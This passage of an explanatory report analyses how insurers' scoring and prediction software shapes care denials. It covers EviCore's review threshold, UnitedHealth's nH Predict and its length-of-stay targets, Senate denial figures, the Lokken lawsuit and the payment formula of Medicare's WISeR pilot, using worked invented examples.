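The fixed denial rate exaggerates the effect. If the scores are accurate, the 3,000 additional requests are stronger than the 2,000 that staff were already seeing, so staff should deny fewer of them. When n requests fall between the two thresholds and their average score is s, the expected number of additional denials is

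n × (1 − s)

With 3,000 requests and an average score of 0.85, that comes to 450 more denials. The total would rise from 500 to 950, still nearly double.

Many of the additional denials may be correct, since the lower threshold also lets through some requests that the plan doesn't cover. The harm depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 5% of the requests they see, wrongful denials rise from 100 to 250.

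Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their workload grows. Gail Miller, a physician who joined EviCore in 2018 and left after nine months, said a supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on cases outside Miller's specialty. At that pace, the 3,000 additional requests would take 200 hours of a doctor's time. Unless the company adds those hours, doctors have less time for each case. EviCore told ProPublica that its clinical staff had high "engagement, satisfaction and retention rates".

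The threshold also affects how much paperwork a request needs. EviCore said it most often denies requests because doctors leave out necessary information. But according to *Beyond compliance* (2026), a guide from Evernorth, the Cigna division that includes EviCore, doctors can now request many radiology, cardiology and gastroenterology services without submitting clinical records, which the system collects only if it can't approve the request immediately. A higher threshold therefore means more patients depend on complete records. Automatic collection should reduce denials for missing information, at least where the doctor's system connects to EviCore's.

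### What EviCore earned from lower spending

EviCore promised insurers that they would spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs for every dollar they paid the company. Its salespeople also boasted of a 15% increase in denials, ProPublica reported.

Some insurers paid EviCore a flat rate for reviews. Others signed risk contracts, under which EviCore took responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brought the cost below that, EviCore kept the difference or split it with the insurer. A former executive said margins on these contracts were "exponentially higher". Medicare's WISeR pilot also pays reviewers from the spending they prevent.

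In the invented example, if each scan cost $1,000, the 750 additional denials would avoid $750,000 of spending before any appeals. Under a risk contract, EviCore could keep some or all of that money. Under a flat rate, it would keep none, but it could cite the savings when the contract came up for renewal. The $750,000 includes the cost of necessary scans as well as unnecessary ones.

Lower spending alone doesn't show that EviCore refused necessary care. Insurers cite studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments wasteful or ineffective, and EviCore says its reviews protect patients from unnecessary procedures. But a former employee in its radiation oncology program said executives asked staff to watch the guidelines more closely for a particular client "because we're not showing savings". This account conflicts with EviCore's statement that it treats all clients alike.

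Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by payment that depends on reducing claims or approvals, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

### Looking for the dial from outside

The denial rates that reporters could obtain are weak evidence about the threshold. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish these rates, EviCore had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, while the Medicare figure covers a much wider range of care, so the gap could exist even if EviCore never adjusted the threshold.

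Vermont's Medicaid program hired EviCore to review requests for scans, and its records show that EviCore's denial rate for cardiac imaging ranged from 6.1% in one three-month period to almost 15% in another. A change in EviCore's threshold for reviewing requests could explain the difference, but so could a change in the mix of requests. Vermont said it did not believe EviCore had made unfair or unsound recommendations.

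Cardiology requests in Vermont also fell by 38% in just over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order fewer inappropriate services once they know the latest evidence. Doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting EviCore is so difficult. Either way, a denial rate doesn't count the requests that doctors decide not to make.

The case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, shows how hard it can be to judge even a single denial. In late 2021, EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization his doctor had requested. It later approved a less expensive stress test, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after having it. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted considered the catheterization appropriate, while the fourth would have chosen the stress test. Cupp's family sued, but their lawyer dropped EviCore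 and UnitedHealthcare from the lawsuit. Both companies declined to discuss Cupp's case with ProPublica, and the reporting does not establish whether the threshold played any part.

Auditors found other faults. In 2018, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients by failing to update its cancer guidelines. EviCore retrained its staff. In 2024, Connecticut fined the company $16,000 for more than 77 violations in 196 files, or about $200 per violation. Auditors who read only denied files would probably miss a change in the threshold, because each file would still show that a clinician had applied a guideline. To detect the change, they would also need the scores and a record of the threshold on each date. ProPublica learned about the dial from insiders, a decade after the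 merger that created EviCore.

### "AI Limited to Approvals"

Insurers often say that they use AI only to approve care. Evernorth says automation "can never be used to deny a request". In June 2026, two insurance trade groups, AHIP and BCBSA, gave state regulators a presentation, *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), with a slide headed "AI Limited to Approvals". The commitment on that slide is only that a licensed and qualified clinician will review every denial based on medical necessity, which "reflects existing practices". A company could keep that commitment wherever it set the threshold for sending requests to review.

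Whether the slogan is misleading depends on what the software is compared with. Suppose the company in the example had no software and staff reviewed all 10,000 requests. If the 5,000 strongest had an average score of 98%, staff would deny about 100 of them, in addition to the 950 denials among the rest. Software with a 95% threshold would prevent those 100 denials, and a 75% threshold would prevent 550. Insurers can therefore fairly say that the software only reduces denials compared with full human review.

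Once the software is in place, though, someone chooses the threshold, and raising it from 75% to 95% adds 450 denials. A company with no software could also review more or fewer cases, but a score lets it send the weakest requests to staff first and quickly change how many they review. The comparison with full human review assumes the insurer would have reviewed all these services without software. Cigna began denying some claims for nerve tests only after batch signing made denials inexpensive. Faster screening could likewise encourage insurers to require approval for more services, although ProPublica did not show this happened at EviCore.

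Similar systems may be common. In the state regulators' survey, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI for prior authorization approvals, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Any system that approves requests by score needs a threshold. In an American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians thought AI was increasing prior authorization denials, KFF Health News reported, but the survey measured opinion.

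KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. If a company counted only decisions made entirely by software, it would report zero denials at either threshold. The number of automatic approvals would be more useful because it changes with the threshold, falling from 8,000 to 5,000 in the example.

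### The June 2025 pledge

On June 23, 2025, dozens of insurers, including Cigna, promised the federal government six changes to prior authorization. They would standardize electronic requests, require approval for fewer services, honor a previous insurer's approvals for 90 days, explain decisions more clearly, answer more requests in real time and have medical professionals review all clinical denials. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said this effort, unlike earlier ones, would succeed because it had metrics, deadlines and oversight, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). But the pledge is voluntary, so CMS can't enforce it, according to Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025).

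Insurers' promise of real-time answers gives a company a reason to keep its threshold low. In 2027, insurers are to answer in real time at least 80% of "electronic prior authorization approvals (with all needed clinical documentation)", according to AHIP (2025), their trade group. The target is a share of approvals, so denials don't count. If every request in the example is electronic and complete, and only the software answers in real time, 84% of approvals are immediate at the 75% threshold, which meets the target, and 57% are at the 95% threshold, which does not.

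A company could also reach the target by denying more requests. At the 95% threshold, the software approves 5,000 requests immediately. If staff approved only 1,250 of the other 5,000 and denied the rest, 80% of approvals would be immediate. No insurer is known to have done this, and patients and doctors would surely object. Basing the target on all requests and counting denials separately would remove this loophole.

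Aetna reported in 2026 that it already processed 83% of prior authorizations in real time. The industry as a whole has published more about its promise to require fewer approvals. Insurers estimated 6.5 million fewer requests in 2026, a cut of about 11% overall and more than 15% for Medicare Advantage, according to AHIP's *Reducing Scope of Claims Subject to Prior Authorization* (2026). Cigna removed 345 services from its process and estimated a reduction of about 15%.

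These are the insurers' own estimates, not counts of requests in 2026. Each plan listed the billing codes for which it no longer required approval and calculated how many of its 2024 requests involved those codes. Under the commitment, insurers could include cuts made since January 2024, well before the pledge. They may also add new requirements, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care*. AHIP's description of the method does not mention subtracting them.

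The cuts can spare doctors a lot of paperwork while preventing few denials, because insurers considered approval rates, among other things, when choosing which services to drop. If a service always gets approved, dropping the requirement prevents no denials, though it slightly raises the insurer's overall denial rate. AHIP did not specify which services its members had dropped, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*. The "public dashboards" that CMS administrator Mehmet Oz had suggested in 2025 did not exist a year later.

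Even an immediate approval doesn't guarantee payment. Independent Health, which signed the pledge, approved Jocelyn Austin's admission to an addiction treatment center in 2025 but later refused to pay. The center billed her more than $12,000. The insurer told KFF Health News that the services did not match the care it had authorized and that the medical record did not sufficiently support the bill. An approval like Austin's could still count toward the pledge's target.

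The 11% estimate also leaves out self-funded employer plans. LaPointe (2026) reported in *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that five large employers, including Amazon, Google and Meta, agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their own plans. Faster answers depend partly on electronic connections for prior authorization, which insurers in federal programs must offer from January 1, 2027. Heath (2026) reported in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that few of these insurers were ready in mid-November and most were struggling to connect their computer systems.

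## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and staff targets set by a prediction

Hospitals often discharge older patients to a nursing home for a few weeks of therapy or skilled nursing, and the patients' Medicare Advantage plans decide how long to keep paying. Many plans leave this work to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. Its software, nH Predict, estimates the day a patient will leave. UnitedHealth says the estimate only helps people plan. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in a series for STAT, a health news outlet, that managers also used the estimate as a target for their staff.

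### A prediction from six million past patients

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and produces a six-page report estimating the length of stay, the hours of therapy and the help the patient will need afterwards. The software predicted a 17-day stay for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease.

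That number describes how long similar patients stayed. Medicare coverage depends on whether this patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, of a kind that only a nursing home can practically provide. A patient may still meet that standard on day 40, or stop meeting it on day 10, regardless of how long similar patients stayed. Therapy that only keeps a patient from getting worse can also qualify. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days for patients who meet the standard.

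Past stays also ended for reasons that had nothing to do with recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends partly on family support, whether the patient's home is accessible and what the patient can afford. A model trained on such stays will underestimate what some patients need. It could also overestimate, because nursing homes long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary. Tom Scully, the former Medicare chief who founded naviHealth, said many patients used to stay 20 days because the rules allowed it. The company says its database includes Medicare Advantage members but has not disclosed its exact sources. It had published no study of the tool's accuracy when STAT reported on the tool.

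### Ten patients with the same estimate

In this invented example, ten patients look the same in the software's data, but they need 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 28 and 38 days of skilled care. The average is 17, so an accurate model predicts 17 days for each of them. The prediction is right for one patient, too long for six and too short for three. The errors are lopsided because a recovery can take weeks longer than the average but can't take less than zero days.

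Suppose the insurer now stops paying on day 17 and everyone still there goes home.

| | Patients stay as long as they need | Payment stops on day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 17 days | 13.5 days |
| Average gap between prediction and stay | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Days of needed care left unpaid | 0 | 35 |

The prediction now looks twice as accurate, although nobody has improved the software. The three sickest patients lose all 35 days. If naviHealth adds these shorter stays to its database, the next prediction for similar patients will be 13.5 days, and stopping payment at 13.5 days would lower the following prediction to about 12. Outsiders don't know whether naviHealth updates its database this way.

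Once staff are working to make actual stays match the predictions, comparing the two is not enough to test the predictions. A fair test would use stays that the predictions could not have influenced, or look at what happened to patients after they left.

### The 1% target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company applied the target to the total days for each case manager's patients, so ten people with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay 101.

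This is less severe than stopping every payment on the predicted day, because a short stay can make up for a long one. The ten patients in the example need 170 days in total, as predicted, so their case manager could meet the target without stopping payment for anyone who still needed care.

But real caseloads vary by chance. Suppose 50 of a case manager's patients finish their stays each month, and they vary as much as those ten. Even if the predictions are right on average and everyone leaves at the proper time, the total will run more than 1% over in about 44% of months, and more than 3% over, the earlier target, in about 34%. These differences nearly cancel out across tens of thousands of patients, so a 1% target could be a sensible check on a whole company but a poor measure of one employee.

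A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients. When case managers missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors looked into the reasons. Former case managers remembered it differently. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said a supervisor told her, "Amber, you have to do less than 3," and later less than 1. Lynch had missed the length-of-stay target and also paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager had 27 patients at once, and 40 in one recent week.

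Case managers who are over the target can push to end long stays, but they can't make a patient who recovers quickly stay longer. The 2023 target also included "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or soon return to the hospital. If a patient with a 17-day prediction goes back to the hospital on day 3, the case manager gains 14 days to use on other patients' stays, so the readmission improves the manager's score unless naviHealth adjusts for it.

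Case managers make recommendations, but only a naviHealth physician can deny care. In 2021, staff complained in internal messages that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that naviHealth was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read the whole file.

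One training document told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the prediction was based on similar patients nationwide and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the aim was to get evidence from the nursing home. But a case manager who asks this is assuming the average is correct until somebody proves otherwise.

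Several former employees thought the software was useful but objected to how managers used it after Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, took over in May 2020. One said it became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". If they are right, the software stayed roughly the same while the target changed, so the target would be the more likely cause of any additional harm. But the evidence is a handful of recollections and some internal documents, and nobody has counted wrongful denials from before and after the takeover.

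In at least one earlier case, a physician relied on the prediction. In June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the tool predicted 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. Records show that a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in finding that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care.

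Patients who won an appeal sometimes gained only a few more days of coverage. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a patient won, so that the review could start again. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third. He came home with a fever and was back in the hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to going home has been removed, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

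### The company's sworn account

UnitedHealth describes a different process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court brief that relies on sworn statements from its staff. According to the brief, about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only physicians, of whom there are about 122, can deny it. The physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's return home, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, an earlier KFF Health News article, quotes a naviHealth spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only". It also reports that naviHealth's website advertised savings from restricting care.

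According to the brief, coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although they choose the final dates. So even by the company's account, the prediction influences when a patient might be denied. Reviews have to happen at some point, and an early one may end in approval, but a patient with a short prediction may face more reviews, each with some chance of a mistake. EviCore's threshold also affected denials, although it didn't issue them.

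Medicare's rules for 2024 allow insurers to use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but not to end coverage on the prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient first. The rules do not specify how much weight a physician may give the prediction during that reassessment.

### The Senate's figures

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry in May 2023, two months after STAT's first article, and collected more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff's report, gave denial rates that insurers had not been required to publish for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay.

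UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its published denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because these facilities account for a small share of requests.

| Insurer and year | Nursing homes | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
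| UnitedHealthcare, 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Humana, 2019 | 7.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| Humana, 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS, 2019 | 18.8% | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| CVS, 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

Rehabilitation hospitals provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients with complex needs who see a doctor daily. Insurers have a strong financial reason to refuse to cover stays in these hospitals. In traditional Medicare in 2022, even an average nursing home stay cost about $14,650, against $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. UnitedHealthcare said the report "mischaracterizes" its clinical practices and ignores Medicare criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*.

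### Which figures could reflect nH Predict

All the rates in the table are for requests to enter a facility. The 1% target applied to patients already in one, and the subcommittee did not publish figures on how many stays insurers cut short. Its report therefore can't show whether the target led to wrongful denials.

UnitedHealth has also sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If that is true, something else caused the steep rises in denials there. By the subcommittee's figures, UnitedHealthcare denied roughly 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and these two types of hospital accounted for about 21,000 of the increase, or 40%.

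The denial rate for nursing homes rose ninefold, but it is disputed whether nH Predict played any part in admissions. UnitedHealth has sworn that physicians never relied on the tool to deny an admission, and that coordinators have not used it in prior authorization since May 2023. The second statement suggests that coordinators did use it before then, including during the years in the table. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

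Whatever raised denials at the hospitals may have raised them at nursing homes too. Whether nursing home denials rose more depends on how the increase is measured. The nursing home rate grew by a much larger factor, but it rose 11 percentage points, while the hospital rates rose 28 and 30.

Another possible explanation is rules written by people. Ross and Herman reported that until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve nursing home care for certain groups, including most people who already lived in a nursing home and many with dementia. They had to send these requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed that, but said it did not know the denial rates. It said the cases were complex and needed a physician's judgment.

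Other software may have contributed. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a program that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the increase came from evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. If so, at least some of the additional denials were correct.

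Humana's figures are also evidence against blaming nH Predict alone. Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for nursing homes fell slightly between 2019 and 2022. It is unclear how many of those requests naviHealth handled. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, which the subcommittee connected to training sessions for reviewers, not to software.

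The documents also show that CVS, which owns Aetna, tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many cases that the company thought should be denied. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often because it would lose savings. The company told the subcommittee that its software could not issue a final denial.

A UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. The subcommittee pointed out that this might correct only the denials that somebody would challenge. The Cigna example showed that these are the only wrongful denials that cost an insurer money.

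Shorter facility stays do not necessarily harm patients on average. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* found that Medicare Advantage patients were 1.5 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital and, in the 100 days after discharge, spent 1.9 more days at home or elsewhere in the community. The study compares two insurance programs, not patients with and without nH Predict. Average results can also be good while a minority of patients are seriously harmed, like the three in the example who needed more than 17 days.

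### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at home in May 2022. According to his family's complaint, UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of physical therapy in a nursing home and then said he could safely leave. The family appealed, lost, and paid about $150,000 for his care until he died in July 2023. They blame nH Predict, but UnitedHealth denies that the tool was responsible.

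His estate filed a proposed class action in Minnesota on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit". According to The Hospitalist, the complaint alleges that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal denials. It also alleges a "90% error rate", but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

The Medicare Act preempts almost all state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except rules on licensing and solvency. It leaves even less room for state law than ERISA, which exempts state insurance law from preemption. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims as preempted. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because he could decide them by reading UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and physicians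 would make coverage decisions.

The court will therefore consider who or what made the decisions, but not whether each patient needed more care, because that would raise questions of Medicare law again. The plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how many denials were wrongful, and they could lose even if many were, as long as physicians made the decisions.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence on the named plaintiffs alone, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, she told the company to give the plaintiffs records of how the tool works, its design goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, the savings UnitedHealth expected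 from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. Many of these records go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019.

Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may be able to use the staff records to show whether managers enforced the 1% target, but without the data they will find it hard to test whether the predictions suited the patients.

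To explain why the older records mattered, Elkins wrote that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate had more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That figure combines all three types of facility, but later in the same order Elkins accepted that the company does not use the tool at two of them. She was deciding which documents were relevant, not what had caused the denials.

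### A dispute over what members lost

In August 2026 the two sides argued about damages. The plaintiffs want compensation for a "price premium", the amount they say members overpaid for policies worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. They would then not have to prove what each patient lost when coverage ended. But UnitedHealth points out that many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium.

In *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth asked to add a defense called the filed rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. Medicare officials review the bids that plans submit each year. UnitedHealth says it learned only in April 2026 that the plaintiffs were accusing it of misleading those officials. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they had disclosed the overpayment theory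 in July 2024 and that the request came too late. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for asking the judge to certify a class from September to December 31, 2026. UnitedHealth's response is due in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after Lokken's estate sued. As of August 2026, neither side had questioned a witness under oath about the facts.

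### The suit against Humana

Patients also filed a proposed class action against Humana in late 2023 over its use of nH Predict. Humana responded, in a statement quoted by Ross and Herman, that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physicians deny them. Like UnitedHealth, Humana can argue that the Medicare Act preempts state-law claims. A contract claim like the one in Lokken would depend on what Humana promised in its plan documents about who makes decisions.

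UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, competes with Humana. If the 1% target covered all of naviHealth's clients, a competitor's subsidiary was setting the goal for how long Humana's patients stayed. Humana may have known little about it. In an August 2020 policy, Humana said that some contractors might use artificial intelligence in their work for the company.

The family of Susan Hagood, an 80-year-old in North Carolina, joined the suit. In late 2022 her doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital, but Humana would pay only for a nursing home. Humana stopped paying after two weeks there, although her family said she was still incapacitated. An administrative law judge upheld the decision to stop. If UnitedHealth's sworn account of the tool is right, nH Predict could have influenced only that decision, not Humana's refusal to pay for the hospital.

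## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays reviewers from the spending they prevent

On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing prior authorization in traditional Medicare for a group of treatments that it suspects doctors overuse. The six-year pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help review requests, and CMS pays the company a share of what Medicare saves when the company refuses one. EviCore's risk contracts also let a reviewer profit from lower spending. Those contracts are private, but CMS publishes its payment formula for WISeR, and federal law lets anyone request the agency's records.

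### Why CMS wanted the pilot

WISeR applies to 13 services, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS had planned to include two more services but put them off in April (*Medicare Program; Delayed Implementation of Certain Prior Authorization for Select Services*, 2026).

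CMS made its case for the pilot in the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), which invited companies to apply. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor who does more earns more. One estimate put Medicare's 2022 spending on low-value care, which has little benefit or more risk than benefit, at $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion. Unneeded surgery can also injure patients. CMS cited a 2019 study estimating that treatment by doctors and suppliers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse had contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

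CMS also had evidence that prior authorization could save money safely. It already required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, and an evaluation of that program found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare normally covers its regional contractors' review costs, so the ambulance result is weak evidence about reviewers who earn more when they deny requests.

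The agency looked for services that already had published coverage rules and that patients could safely wait for. It also wanted each service to cost more than reviewing a request for it. That condition resembles the calculation behind Cigna's PxDx list. As software makes reviews less expensive, more services will meet the condition.

Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS announced WISeR in June 2025, within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back prior authorization. CMS sees no contradiction, saying in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pledge removes requirements that had become unnecessary in Medicare Advantage, while WISeR adds them only for services vulnerable to waste and abuse.

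### From request to denial

A doctor in a pilot state can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the company three days to answer an ordinary request and two to answer an urgent one. An approval lasts 120 days.

The company may not deny a request based on its software alone. A clinician must review every denial, although PxDx showed that signing one can take very little time. After a denial, the doctor who requested the treatment can resubmit the request as often as necessary and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

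The doctor can't appeal the refusal, however. Medicare's appeal process starts only when it denies a claim, so the doctor would have to treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and wait for the denial. Before the treatment, the doctor must give the patient a written notice that Medicare may not cover it. Either the patient or the clinic therefore risks the full cost, and patients who go without treatment because they can't take that risk don't appear in the appeal statistics.

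A clinic that skips the prior authorization request also risks a denial. The company reviewing its claim asks for medical records, and Medicare denies the claim if none arrive within 45 days. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told hospitals there that it had "high volumes of returned mail", so some clinics may never have received a letter asking for records.

The companies have said little about what their AI does. In its slides, Innovaccer mentions "multiple AI tools" and a search for better software to read scanned pages, and concedes that it could do more to explain how it uses AI. CMS wants the companies' AI to approve as many requests as possible automatically. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals where the coverage criteria were very clear.

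### The payment formula

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays the company

P = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q

B, the regional benchmark, is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient had the service. It includes most other care on the same claim but not the patient's own share of the cost. D is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The formula includes D so that the company doesn't earn money for savings that predate it. The 0.25 is the company's share. Q depends on a quality score and can be 1, 0.95 or 0.9. For a claim that the company reviews after treatment, CMS replaces B with the actual amount Medicare would have paid.

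The company earns nothing for an approval. It also earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval, or if someone wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid the company when an appeal succeeds, the company has to return the money.

Suppose the benchmark is $2,000 and D is zero, so a refusal is worth $500 to the company. If doctors and patients appeal 12% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals, roughly as in Medicare Advantage, the company keeps its payment for 90.4% of refusals and earns an average of $452 per refusal. The table also includes a 15% share for comparison.

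| Company's share | Average per refusal, full quality score | Average per refusal, lowest quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the actual rate) | $452 | $407 |
| 15% (hypothetical) | $271 | $244 |

The discount D makes little difference unless Medicare was already denying many claims. At 3%, the figure in CMS's illustration, it reduces the $452 to $438.

The quality score also has a small effect on pay. A company that earns at least 85% of the available points loses nothing, one with 60% to 84% loses 5% of its pay, and one with less than 60% loses 10%. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom would still earn more than before if it increased its paid refusals by more than about 11%. But CMS can also demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment entirely or remove a company from the pilot, and it says that a high rate of inaccurate decisions may lead to removal.

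CMS says companies "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials". The main penalty for a single inappropriate denial is losing the payment, so the company earns nothing, just as it would have if it had approved the request. An insurer that loses an ERISA lawsuit is in a similar position. The company must also cover the cost of handling resubmissions, which CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* encourages it to decide correctly the first time.

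As with Cigna's batch denials, accuracy has little effect on the company's income unless many people appeal. If appeals are always decided correctly, the company in the example earns an average of $440 from a wrong refusal and $500 from a right one. If half of refusals were appealed, it would average only $250 from a wrong one.

The formula can also count a delay as a saving. If a doctor waits more than 120 days to resubmit a refused request, CMS treats it as new. The company keeps its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the new request and Medicare pays for the treatment. If it refuses again, it can earn a second payment for the same patient.

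### How many requests a company has to refuse

The companies pay for every review but earn nothing from approvals, so they must refuse some requests to cover their costs. In the example, a company earns $452 per refusal. If each review costs $50, the company must refuse about 11% of requests to break even. If AI lowers the cost of a review to $10, it must refuse only about 2%. Automation could therefore reduce the pressure to deny care, although each additional refusal would still earn the company $452.

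The companies also earn nothing when doctors stop asking for treatments that Medicare doesn't cover, even though this saves Medicare just as much as a refusal. CMS requires the companies to educate doctors and suggest alternatives when they refuse a request, but the better doctors learn the coverage rules, the fewer refusals the companies are paid for.

A planned exemption for reliable doctors has a similar flaw. Starting in July 2026, doctors who submit at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved can skip further reviews. For a doctor with ten requests, a second refusal is therefore enough to prevent the exemption and keep the doctor in the program. No company is known to have refused a request for that reason. A company might gain little by doing so, because reviewing a doctor whose requests are nearly all sound costs money and produces few refusals.

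### What a public-records lawsuit uncovered

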